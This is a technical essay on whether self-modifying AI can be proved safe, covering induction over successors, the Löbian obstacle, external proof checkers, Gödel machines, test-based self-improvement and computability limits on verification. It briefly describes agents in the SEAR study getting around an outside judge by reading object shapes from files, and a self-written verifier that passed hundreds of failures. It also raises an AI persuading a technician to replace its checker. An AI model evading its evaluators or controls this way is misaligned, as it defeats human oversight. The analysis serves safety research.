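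If one unsafe set contains another, a proof for the larger set also covers the smaller, which is a reason to exclude as many states as possible. But each addition to the set leaves fewer invariants to choose from and needs a formula that people accept as a fair translation of what they meant. Anyone can read N = 0 and dispute it, although proving that it is unreachable is not easy. "Humanity keeps control of its future" is closer to what most people want, but someone must turn it into mathematics before a verifier can check it.

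For self-driving cars, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a compromise in which the car must obey a full rulebook in specified scenarios and a smaller core of safety rules everywhere else. Similarly, a self-modifying AI could be required to follow detailed rules about human control in a few well-understood uses, and only to avoid causing human extinction in all others. That minimal condition would then have to hold in unfamiliar situations, where the world model is least reliable.

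## Carrying the proof through self-modification

A proof that one program avoids the unsafe states does not cover the programs that replace it. A self-modifying AI may run thousands of versions in succession, and most of them do not exist when people write the proof. The usual way to cover them all is induction, which means proving that the first version is safe and that every safe version installs only safe successors.

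### The induction over successors

The argument fails if "safe" means only that nothing goes wrong while a version is running. In the fish tank example, a rewrite that only deletes the 28-degree limit would count as safe, because the water stays cool until the next rewrite raises the switch-off point.

The property therefore has to cover successors as well. Call a version *good* if:

1. no unsafe state occurs while it runs;
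2. every successor it can install is good.

The definition can be stated without the circular use of "good" in condition 2. A set of programs is *closed* if every program in it meets condition 1 and can install only programs from the same set. A program is good if it belongs to some closed set. Proving an AI safe forever then means finding one closed set that contains its first version. It would not work to start with safe programs that never modify themselves and repeatedly add safe programs whose successors are all already on the list, because a program that can keep rewriting itself forever would never qualify.

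Whether a program is safe also depends on the state of the world when it takes over. Suppose a new controller runs the heater for three hours before its first reading, which can warm the water by six degrees. If the water is at 24 degrees when the controller is installed, it will reach 30 at most, but if it is at 26, it could reach 32 and injure the fish. The closed set should therefore contain pairs of a program and a state of the world. Such a set is an invariant like those in the earlier proofs, except that installing a successor also counts as a step.

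Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind interviewed in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), describes the versions of an AI before and after a rewrite as a parent and a child. The parent's total effect on the world includes whatever its descendants do, so people have to understand every child it could produce.

Carrying the proof through self-modification is easy if there are few possible rewrites. If a controller can only set its switch-off point to a whole number of degrees from 20 to 28, there are nine versions to check. But people want self-improving AI because it might find improvements that nobody anticipated. A natural rule for such an AI is to install a successor only after proving that the successor is good, but this is difficult when the successor follows the same rule.

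### The Löbian obstacle

The AI writes its proofs in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference. We assume that T includes basic arithmetic and that a program could list T's axioms. We write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T".

Suppose the AI takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. By reading the successor's code, the parent can establish that

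if the successor takes action a, then □Safe(a).

To approve the successor, it needs to know that

if the successor takes action a, then Safe(a).

The missing step is □Safe(a) → Safe(a), which means that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe. The parent needs this for every action because it can't foresee what the successor will do. A parent that relies on all its successor's conclusions needs □φ → φ for every statement φ.

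In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. So if T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1 and the safety of every action. A parent using T could then approve any successor.

The proof is short if one accepts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Let T′ be T with "not φ" as an extra axiom.
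2. In T′, φ is false, so □φ must be false too. T′ therefore proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "not φ" to T causes no contradiction. T′ can carry out this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must be inconsistent. So "not φ" contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* says that an agent *tiles* itself when it keeps generating successors like itself, and calls the agent's inability to establish trust in those successors the *Löbian obstacle*.

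Despite this obstacle, the successor may be safe and T may be reliable. A stronger theory can often prove that everything T proves is true, as set theory does for ordinary arithmetic. The parent can also still check the successor's actions one by one. But by Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(a) → Safe(a) only if it also proves Safe(a), so the parent would have to find each safety proof itself and would gain little from a successor that is better at finding them.

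The obstacle also doesn't affect safety arguments that don't depend on the successor's reasoning, such as the one about the weak aquarium heater.

### Weaker forms of self-trust

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) examines ways for an agent to approve successors without trusting its own theory completely. The simplest is to give each child a weaker theory. T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, and each Tₖ₊₁ is Tₖ with added axioms that whatever Tₖ proves is true. A parent using T₅ can then approve a child using T₄. After five rewrites, the agent is using T₀ and cannot approve another successor this way. Each version can also prove less than its parent could, even though self-modification is meant to improve the agent.

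Another approach, *parametric polymorphism*, allows an unlimited series of versions to use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, along with the axioms

if κ > 0 and □φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1),

where □ now means provable in this extended theory. The parent has to prove that its action is safe for κ steps. Suppose that its child, acting one step later, will take only actions that it has proved safe for κ steps. From this the parent can conclude only that they are safe for κ − 1 steps, but one step has already passed, so κ − 1 steps are all it needs.

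These axioms avoid the contradiction that arises from Löb's theorem. If κ is 0, they hold trivially, so every theorem that follows from them holds for κ = 0. If κ is 1, they hold as long as the theorems hold for κ = 0, which they do. By induction, the theorems hold for every whole number κ. A person who follows this argument can conclude that the AI's action is safe for any number of steps.

The AI cannot draw this conclusion in its own theory. It cannot even prove that κ > 0, because it could then prove its own consistency. This limits what it can learn from its successors. If a successor proves that a bridge will hold, a fact unrelated to κ, the parent can conclude only that the bridge will hold if κ > 0.

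Fallenstein and Soares (2015) observe in *Vingean Reflection* that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. A useful model therefore has to let the agent reason about the standard its successor uses to choose actions, without knowing what those actions will be. They study agents that act only on formal proofs because they consider this the best available model, but they think real agents are unlikely to work entirely that way, so their results may not carry over to the systems people build.

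A self-modifying AI can also fail by trusting its successors too much. Suppose it must press a button at some point, and each version can prove that its successor will make sure this happens. Every version may then leave the job to the next, and the button is never pressed. This *procrastination paradox* affects liveness goals. Excluding an unsafe state is less vulnerable, because the state would have to occur at some particular step, and a proof that covers any number of steps covers that one.

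Kumar and his team tried to build a working example of a related idea, *model polymorphism*. According to Creighton, it requires a proof that an action is safe for an arbitrary number of steps, with the number hidden from the proof system. The team wanted a machine-checked theorem about several steps of self-reflection. They used Botworld, a toy environment in which they could check every detail, and a theorem prover for higher-order logic, which can express statements about functions and sets of sets. This was a massive undertaking, partly because existing software had little support for self-reference. The team built much of the necessary infrastructure but had not completed the theorem by the time of the interview in 2019. Kumar suggested that the problem might also be solved with logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. This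 approach would replace proof with well-founded confidence.

### A checker outside the system

Designers can avoid the problem of self-trust by keeping the judgement out of the AI. Suppose they build a small program K on separate hardware, and K installs a new version only if it comes with a valid proof in T that:

1. no unsafe state occurs while the version runs;
2. the version cannot alter K or the hardware K runs on;
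3. the version cannot put new code into operation, on this or any other machine, except through K.

Each proof concerns a single version. The designers don't have to prove in T that K's approvals are correct, because they carry out the induction themselves. They assume that whatever T proves about these conditions is true. The first version can then be replaced only through K, so the second also meets the conditions, and so on for each later version. By Löb's theorem, T cannot prove the designers' assumption, but they use it outside T and have to accept it only once, before the AI starts.

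Condition 1 can bring the obstacle back. If a version chooses its ordinary actions by looking for safety proofs in T, proving condition 1 requires showing that such proofs are reliable. K therefore has to check those actions too, unless something simpler makes the version safe, such as a physical limit on what it can do.

A checker of this kind can refuse anything that arrives without a proof, so it doesn't have to decide whether arbitrary code is safe, which no program can do in general. It will therefore refuse some safe versions. T and K stay the same until people replace them. The AI can improve its memory, planning and methods for finding proofs, but it cannot change what counts as a proof.

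The designers must trust T, K's code and the hardware. K can be short enough for many people to inspect. Conditions 2 and 3 are harder to establish because they are claims about the world. An AI might persuade a technician to replace K, or give a stranger instructions for building another AI without a checker. A fixed checker removes the logical obstacle, but the proofs still need a world model that includes these possibilities.

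### Safety rules inside the code

The checker might instead be part of the AI's own code. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that no rule in that code can be guaranteed to last. They study programs that read their own source code and simulate it for a limited time. An evaluator judges the result, and a modifier then produces the next version. Their main theorem is that for any such program and any target source code, some finite series of rewrites turns the first into the second.

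This result has a corollary titled "No internal hard invariants". Wherever a safety rule sits in the code, some series of rewrites changes it. The evaluator cannot protect the rule permanently, because the evaluator is code too. Unconditional protection therefore requires a boundary outside the program.

This result does not describe what a given program will do, which limits its importance for safety proofs. The proof assumes an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that runs through all possible texts until the desired code appears in the program's stored data. Another modifier then outputs that code as the next version. The proof never shows that the original program would adopt these replacements.

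Under the paper's definition, the evaluator V and modifier M stored in a program determine its next version. A program whose M always returns the code unchanged fits this definition and stays the same forever, so it is a counterexample to the theorem as written. The proof does show that, for any given code, some choice of V and M leads to it.

Zhang and colleagues remark that a stricter evaluator restricts the rewrites a system actually makes, but not the code it could reach in principle. A safety proof concerns the rewrites the system can actually make. For example, the fish-tank controller that can change only its switch-off point keeps its limit of 28, even though that limit is stored in rewritable memory.

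The corollary is still a useful warning that a rule in rewritable memory is protected only by the behavior of the surrounding code. A proof that the rule survives must therefore cover all the code that could change it and assume that no intruder or hardware fault alters the memory. In discussing policy, Zhang and colleagues call human and institutional oversight "presently the only" natural boundary. Their formal result doesn't support that preference, and the corollary also lists hardware and an external runtime (the software environment in which a program runs).

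### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its software, accepts a rewrite on different grounds. Its initial software consists of a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms about the hardware, the environment, the starting state and the machine's rewards. As Zhang and colleagues restate it, the theorem that the searcher must prove before a rewrite is

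u(switch now) > u(do not switch now),

where u is the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime. Not switching includes continuing to look for other rewrites. A proof therefore shows that the rewrite is better than waiting for anything the searcher might find later, which is why Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal.

In their restatement, this optimality requires consistent axioms. Consistent axioms can still be false, so consistency does not guarantee that the comparison holds for a real machine.

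Even if the axioms are true, the proof doesn't rule out extinction. Suppose the present software has an expected reward of 100 and no risk of killing anyone. A rewrite has a 99% chance of earning 1,000 and a 1% chance of killing everyone and earning nothing. Its expected reward is 990, so if the searcher finds a proof, the machine installs the rewrite.

Penalizing extinction changes the values being compared, but the theorem still shows only that the new software is better than the old. Even a machine whose only aim is to make human survival more likely will replace software that has a 2% risk of extinction with software that has a 1% risk. If it finds no proof that a replacement is better, it keeps running its initial problem solver, whether or not that is safe.

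One could require a proof of a different theorem before accepting a rewrite, namely that every later state stays inside an invariant. The Löbian obstacle would then apply if the new software accepted its own rewrites based on proofs from the same axioms.

### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, also rewrites itself but doesn't require a proof. A coding agent edits its own code, and each new version attempts a set of programming tasks. The system archives promising versions and picks the parents of later versions from that archive. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the score rose from 20% to 50%.

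These tests show that some versions became better programmers. They cannot establish either part of the induction, because they cover a limited number of runs and measure skill rather than harm. A version could score higher and also be more likely to take a dangerous shortcut that no task reveals. The benchmark is at least external to the agent, whereas in the more recent Red Queen Gödel Machine the evaluators evolve with the agents. Pu and colleagues point out that when a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the evaluation measures.

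A design closer to the fixed checker appears in Soni (2026), *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*. In his software, Antahkarana, an AI model can propose actions, but a separate control component must issue a single-use token before any of them takes effect. Soni built a small model of this mechanism and had a program check all of its 291 reachable states. In none of them did:

- an action take effect without a valid token;
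- an agent act after a supervisor's order to stop had taken effect;
- an agent use the same token twice.

He also added faults on purpose to make sure the check could fail. The program found each one, and the shortest way it found around the token mechanism took four steps.

In the first form of self-improvement, the system can propose changes only to its policy rules. The proposal language has no terms for the programs that evaluate proposals, so no proposal can request a change to those programs. The system automatically adopts a proposal that makes the policy stricter and passes the tests, but a person must approve any change that makes the policy looser.

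This protects the judge more firmly than an instruction not to touch it. But a stricter policy is not always safer. In the fish tank, a rule that blocks more commands could block the one that turns the heater off.

A later release lets the system change its abilities as well as its policy. Soni checked the decision rule for these changes on all 72 possible inputs. Among other things, the rule requires a verified gain in accuracy and ignores the model's own confidence. In one run on real hardware, accuracy rose from 20% to 70%, and the rule rejected a candidate that had only become more confident.

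The 72 cases cover what the rule does with the evidence it receives, such as a report that a gain was verified, but not whether the tests behind the report would detect a dangerous change. Soni acknowledges that his models are small and finite, that they leave out the learned components and that he graded his own system. He repeated the checks for six later releases and found that the original rules still held. This is useful evidence about those releases, but it doesn't prove the inductive step, because the next release could break the rules.

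Tests become less reliable when a system keeps using a judge that it wrote itself. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents wrote programs for robots and saved useful code and notes for later tasks. In one part of the study, the agents practiced in simulation without instructions or an outside judge. One of these runs produced the saved verifier mentioned earlier, which was wrong about 91% of the attempts it passed.

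The verifier passed 699 later attempts, counting more than 600 failures as successes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports that this run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar runs without the verifier. The run shows how a system can carry a bad standard forward and apply it to new behavior, though one run can't show how often this happens.

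Wang and colleagues had a separate judge grade the final programs. The agents were not supposed to have access to the judge, but some got around the separation, for example by reading the shapes of objects from files. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends setting the safety criteria for a new verifier before testing it and making sure the verifier cannot change them.

Freezing a learned judge does not solve the problem either. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators (2026)* describes image generators that learn from judging their own pictures. As a generator changed, its frozen judge agreed less and less with an external panel. The researchers then updated the judge five times on labels it had produced. Each update restored some agreement, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds.

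A fixed proof checker does not become outdated in this way, though its axioms about the world can.

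## What computability theory rules out and what it leaves open

A proof checker needs someone else to supply the proof. A program that could determine whether any given code is safe would remove that need, but no such program can exist. Several papers conclude from this that nobody can prove an advanced AI safe. Whether that follows depends on the difference between checking every program and checking one particular program.

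### From halting to harm

The *halting problem*, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, is to write a program H that determines, for every program p and every input w, whether p eventually halts on w or runs forever. Suppose H exists. Then someone could write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own code. If H returns yes, D runs forever, and if H returns no, D halts. When D is given its own code, it therefore halts exactly when H returns no. This means H is wrong about D, so no program can solve the halting problem.

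The same limit applies to a program that detects harm. Take any p and w, and write a new program that does the following:

1. It runs p on w in a sealed simulation, so that p cannot affect anything outside.
2. If the simulation halts, it does something harmful, such as switching on the heater in the fish tank for good.

The new program causes harm if and only if p halts on w. A procedure that could decide, for every program, whether it ever causes harm would therefore solve the halting problem.

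In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. *Rice's theorem* states that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.

"Outputs 'ok' on input 0" is a semantic property, whereas "has fewer than 100 lines" is a property of the text and can be checked by counting. Checking the text is sometimes enough to establish safety. For example, if a controller's fixed code contains no instruction to switch on the heater, the controller never switches it on. This check rejects safe programs that contain the instruction but never execute it.

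### One run and all inputs

Suppose a controller ignores the water temperature and tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, switching the heater on permanently if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The fish are safe from the heater if and only if no such number exists. Christian Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 implies that none does, and computers have found no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved it.

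If an exception exists, running the controller for long enough will reveal it. If there is none, running it will never show this, because there is always another number to test. For a single deterministic run, one can therefore confirm that the program reaches a state by running it, but in general one cannot confirm in this way that it never will. (An exception is a run that returns to exactly the same state, since it must then repeat itself forever.)

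Logicians classify such claims by their quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there is". Over all inputs i and numbers of steps n, the claim that a program is never unsafe has the form

for all i and n, the run on input i is not in an unsafe state after n steps.

If a program can recognize unsafe states, anyone can check whether the AI is safe at step n by running it for n steps. A claim that a condition checkable in this way holds for all n is a Π₁ claim (read "pi-one"). The claim is still Π₁ if it covers every input i, because all pairs of i and n can be arranged in a single list.

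The claim that a program always ends well needs another quantifier. If no step leaves the good set, it has the form

for all i, there is an n such that the run on input i is in a good state after n steps.

This is a Π₂ claim. Suppose a controller receives a number i, searches for two primes above i that differ by 2, and then switches permanently to a safe program. It ends well for every input if and only if there are infinitely many such pairs, which is another open problem. Running the controller on one input may confirm that this input ends well, but no finite number of runs can confirm the claim for all inputs. No run can refute the claim either, because a search that hasn't found a pair may still find one later. By contrast, a single run could refute the safety of the Goldbach controller.

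A hypothetical device that answered every halting question would settle every Π₁ claim but not every Π₂ claim. In this sense, proving that a good outcome will occur is harder in general than ruling out a bad one. This ordering applies to the hardest claims of each kind, not to every claim. It is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to switch itself off always ends up off, while ruling out a bad outcome for the Goldbach controller has been an open problem for nearly three centuries.

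### Every program and one program

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the halting-problem reduction to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, 2021). Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that the 2021 paper covers the *harming problem*, whether an AI would harm humans, and the *containment problem*, whether people could contain it. Press reports presented the result as showing that nobody could design complex AI systems without unintended consequences.

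The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusion. The theorem is that

there is no procedure that correctly decides, for every program p, whether p is safe.

A developer needs something different:

for one particular program p, there is a proof that p is safe.

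The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. CSER compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, it is easy to predict the behavior of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

Whether a single program is safe can never be undecidable in this sense. If one procedure always prints "safe" and another always prints "unsafe", one of them is right about any given program, although we may not know which. The question can be undecidable only for an infinite collection of programs.

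However, a particular formal theory T can fail to prove that a harmless program is harmless. Suppose a program searches through all proofs in T and causes harm if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the program never causes harm. But T cannot prove this, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A stronger theory may prove this program harmless, but it will have unprovable cases of its own. CSER remarks that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, and this example is contrived.

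Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection about particular programs by assuming that a superintelligent machine might unpredictably run arbitrary programs as parts of itself. CSER answers that engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't do this, and that even very capable systems don't need to run arbitrary code, because the problems people want them to solve are not arbitrary.

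This reply may concede too much, since running arbitrary code is dangerous only if the code has the means to do harm. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 runs programs that its developers have never seen, and the proof about the kernel doesn't depend on predicting what those programs do. Similarly, an AI could run any code inside a simulation, as long as a verified component limited the simulation's output. The impossibility result becomes relevant again if the AI installs whatever code it finds and gives that code full control, because a proof about such an AI would have to cover every program it might install.

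*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues, despite its title, that computational limits count against a general procedure for certifying AI in open-ended use but don't make every restricted system hard to verify. CSER also does not claim that AI will be predictable in practice, since complex programs can have unintended consequences even when nothing about them is undecidable.

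### Programs that always stop

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from a finite set of models and operations that are already proven to have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Developers could build infinitely many AIs this way, all with that property. A self-modifying AI would stay within the set of programs that have the property as long as every rewrite was one of the permitted combinations.

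Halting suits this method. A feed-forward neural network passes its input once through a fixed series of layers, so it performs a fixed number of calculations and always halts. Two such networks run one after the other also halt. Harmlessness doesn't always carry over when parts are combined. For example, joining two harmless pieces of DNA can produce a harmful one.

A language model may never produce the end marker that halts it, so developers limit the number of steps it can take. But an agent that calls the model in a loop may still run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that eventually forces the entire system into a final state. They would also accept a group of final states that the system can never leave, perhaps 32 of them, small enough for human specialists to examine each one.

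They define acceptable outputs with a *judge*, a function that approves or rejects an output given the input. If inputs are L bits long, there are 2ᴸ of them. A computer could in principle run the network on every input and apply the judge each time, but this is infeasible even for 1,000-bit inputs. Alternatively, it could run the judge while the AI is in use and replace each rejected output with a default that the judge approves. Every output then passes, although the AI becomes slower and perhaps less useful. To exclude extinction, though, the judge would have to reject outputs that could lead to it, so the problems of the world model and the unsafe set remain.

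Melo and colleagues write that once a system is certain to halt, its other non-trivial properties become decidable too. This is true if inputs have a fixed size, but not if they can be any length. For example, a program might take an even number greater than 2 and output "bad" if the number is not the sum of two primes. The program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs "bad" would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproven.

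Real computers have finite memories, which makes questions about them decidable in principle. A computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states, so without outside input it must halt or return to an earlier state within 2ᴹ steps. For one megabit, that limit is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, whereas Melo and colleagues want systems to halt within a number of steps closer to 2⁸⁰.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a guarantee must cover whatever finite configuration the AI moves to next. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide which logical statements are true of all finite structures. But this theorem, too, rules out only an algorithm that works for every statement. Mathematicians can still prove particular statements, such as that every finite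 group of people of different heights has a tallest member.

A more practical problem is that an AI's effects can continue after it halts. The series of versions can also go on forever if each version halts after installing the next, so the counter must cover successors, and no successor may reset it.

### Hacked agents and short horizons

An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, describes how to build agents with provable guarantees of corrigibility, then considers what happens if an attacker overwrites an agent's values. Proposition 4 of the paper states that no program can correctly determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has a positive probability of ever violating corrigibility. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. For any program p, Nayebi constructs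 an agent that violates corrigibility if p halts and otherwise does nothing.

The result assumes that the agent could be any program and that the guarantee has no time limit. It is consistent with Nayebi's own guarantees, which apply to agents built in a specific way and to a finite number of rounds.

Corollary 1 extends the result to *scalable oversight*, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, for instance by debating in front of a human judge. Nayebi models an oversight method as an *oracle*, a hypothetical device that instantly determines whether a record of the supervision is valid. If the agents can also use the oracle, no program with access to it can identify every agent that ever misbehaves. The agents' access matters because an overseer with answers to all halting questions could identify every ordinary program that ever misbehaves, but not every program that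 has access to the same answers.

Nayebi notes that for debate and some other methods, an ordinary program can check the records. The oracle then adds nothing, and the corollary reduces to Proposition 4. The corollary assigns the misbehaving agents to a class of Π claims, but the appendix proves this for the safe agents instead, which matches the classification above, where "never unsafe" was the Π₁ claim. In the summary *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi says both results "might be folklore".

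Proposition 5 is meant to show that some safety checking is still possible. According to the proposition, a fast randomized test can identify agents that have exactly zero probability of a violation within a chosen number of steps. The number of steps must not grow too quickly with the length of the agent's description, and the tester needs a simulator of the environment. The tester runs the simulation many times, adds random noise to protect private data, and declares the agent safe if the average result is below 1/4.

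A test like this cannot distinguish a zero probability of misbehavior from a small positive one. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs would almost always pass, although it is unsafe by the proposition's standard. Lowering the threshold and adding runs would catch this agent, but not one that misbehaves in one in a billion runs.

The difficulty goes beyond this test. Suppose an agent randomly assigns "true" or "false" to the variables in a logical formula, and misbehaves if the formula is then true. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. A fast test for zero probability would therefore solve the satisfiability problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The paper doesn't address this consequence.

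Limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable if each step has finitely many possible outcomes and the tester can list them all. The tester can then check every possible history, but this may take exponentially long. Nayebi recommends repeatedly verifying safety over short horizons. As with the ten-year guarantees considered earlier, passing one check doesn't ensure that the system will pass the next.

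### Soundness, completeness and speed

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, presents the limits as a choice among three properties of a verification procedure:

- *soundness*: it never certifies a misaligned system;
- *completeness*: it never rejects an aligned one;
- *tractability*: its running time is at most some fixed power of the system's size, up to a constant factor.

Agarwal argues that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and fast, although any two of these are possible. Exact solvers for neural networks of limited size are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Tools that compute over-approximations can be sound and fast, but they fail to certify some safe systems. A procedure that certifies every system is complete and fast, but it is useless because it also certifies unsafe ones.

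One of the paper's two reasons for this trilemma is computational. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out a sound and complete procedure, however long it takes. Agarwal acknowledges that today's language models don't fall into this category, because their context windows and numerical precision are limited. For ordinary neural networks, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying certain simple properties is *NP-complete*, so a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for a large family of problems, including the one with the logical formula. Agarwal goes too far in extending this difficulty to every non-trivial alignment property. For example, checking whether a network outputs 1 on input 0 takes only one run.

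The other reason is statistical, and Agarwal illustrates it with a system that has one parameter, θ. For any x between 0 and 1, the system outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Suppose someone tests it at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 give the same answers on all nine tests, so a sound tester has to reject both, even though the first is aligned. In general, n tests leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide.

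But Agarwal defines a verification procedure as receiving the system itself, parameters included. The procedure could read θ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast. Even a tester who can't see θ could test the system at x = 0.05. An output of 1 means that θ is below 0.05, and the only aligned system that gives any other output has θ equal to exactly 0.05. Agarwal's formal bound avoids this by choosing the boundary after the tester has chosen the tests. The statistical argument therefore applies to testing a system from outside, not to proofs about its code. The computational argument alone is enough to show that the trilemma holds for neural networks as a class, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast solution.

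A result in Gumbau Mezquita's paper has the same limitation. Suppose that at stage t a tester checks a program on the inputs from 0 to t. One can easily construct a series of programs, one for each stage, that behave correctly on the tested inputs and misbehave on all larger ones, so every program passes its tests but is unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita proves this for any method that looks at behavior on finitely many inputs and accepts whatever looks correct. He adds that any verifier that finishes its work can inspect only a limited part of a system's behavior. That is true of tests, but reading a program's code can show what it does on infinitely many inputs, as when the code is the single instruction "output 'ok' whatever the input".

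Completeness is the easiest of the three properties for a safety proof to do without. Developers don't need a verdict on every possible AI if they can find one AI that is both useful and provably safe. The trilemma leaves open whether such an AI exists.

### Whether safety survives the next rewrite

Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. A fixed rule Φ turns the code of any program x into the code of its successor, Φ(x). Let P be the semantic property that counts as safe. Theorem 7 assumes that:

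1. a program that never outputs anything lacks P, and so does its successor;
2. what a successor does depends only on what the current program does, regardless of how its code is written;
3. at least one program with P has a successor without P.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it agrees with its successor about P, meaning that both have P or both lack it. By assumption 2, this agreement is a semantic property. By assumptions 1 and 3, some programs have it and others don't, so the result follows from Rice's theorem.

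According to Corollary 4, even if we know that a program has P, no algorithm can tell whether its successor will have P. Also according to the corollary, safety can be certified to last only if the system eventually stops changing its behavior, in which case Gumbau Mezquita no longer considers it general.

The paper's own example contradicts the first conclusion. In it, P means that a program is *total*, so it gives an output for every input. The successor gives the current program's output on input 0 and no output on any other input, so no successor is total. If we know that the current program has P, a procedure that always prints "no" therefore correctly decides whether its successor has P. No algorithm can decide whether the current program is total, but the corollary assumes that we already know it is. Gumbau Mezquita uses the example only to show that the theorem's assumptions can all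 hold together.

A different example, which is not in the paper, does support the first conclusion. Let P mean that a program outputs "ok" on input 0, and let the successor work as follows:

- on input 0, it runs the current program on input 1 and outputs "ok" if that halts;
- on input 1, it runs the current program on input 1 and outputs a number one higher than the result;
- on any other input, it gives no output.

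This rule meets all three assumptions. Take any program p that needs no input, and let x be a program that outputs "ok" on input 0. On input 1, x runs p and outputs 0 if p halts. We know that x has P, but its successor has P exactly if p halts, so no algorithm can decide for every such x whether its successor has P.

The argument also works if safety means never doing something bad. Let P mean "never outputs 'bad' on input 0", and let the successor output "bad" on input 0 exactly if the current program halts on input 1. Theorem 7 itself doesn't cover this case, because a program that never outputs anything satisfies P. This restriction is significant because a program that does nothing would satisfy many specifications that only exclude harm.

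The second conclusion fails even for the "ok" example. One possible starting program outputs "ok" on input 0 and the number 0 on input 1. Its successor outputs "ok" and 1, the next version outputs "ok" and 2, and so on. The behavior changes with every rewrite, yet induction proves that every version has P, because if one version outputs "ok" on input 0 and a number on input 1, so does the next. This proof exists even though no algorithm can predict the next step for every program under this rule.

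Theorem 7 also doesn't apply to a system that keeps its current program unless it has checked a proof that the successor is *good* in the earlier sense, which covers later successors as well. If the proofs are reliable and every version follows this rule, no good program ever has an unsafe successor. With "good" in place of P, assumption 3 is false, and safety always survives the next rewrite. Assumption 2 is likely to be false too, because two programs can give the same outputs but contain different methods of searching for improvements.

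Gumbau Mezquita partly accepts this. He says that restricting a system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. But the permitted changes need not be few or known in advance, since requiring a proof allows infinitely many rewrites, including some that nobody has thought of. He also objects that checking each new version has no general guarantee of correctness. A fixed proof checker avoids this problem because it only has to check proofs, not assess arbitrary code.

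The system does have to wait for the check to finish. Gumbau Mezquita rightly points out that a new version that starts acting sooner has no certificate until then.

He could reply that a system under such restrictions is not general, because he associates generality with unrestricted self-modification. By that definition, an AI that could do every human job but would not install unproven code would count as narrow. The conflict between generality and lasting safety would then follow largely from the definition, and we would learn little from it about what a provably safe AI could do.

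Gumbau Mezquita also considers having one AI supervise another, with a third supervising the second, and so on. He argues that the uncertainty remains because the AI at the top has no supervisor. His theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself and could change from safe to unsafe. A fixed checker outside the AI can do neither, so it can end the series. It also doesn't have to be as capable as the system it checks.

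## Probability bounds and the screening of each modification

A weaker guarantee lets extinction remain reachable but limits how likely it is. Instead of proving that no history enters the unsafe set U, developers would prove that

Pr(some state hₙ is in U) ≤ ε

for a small number ε, such as one in a million. This requires a world model that assigns probabilities to steps. Where nobody can assign them, for example to the choices of an adversary, the bound has to hold for every choice.

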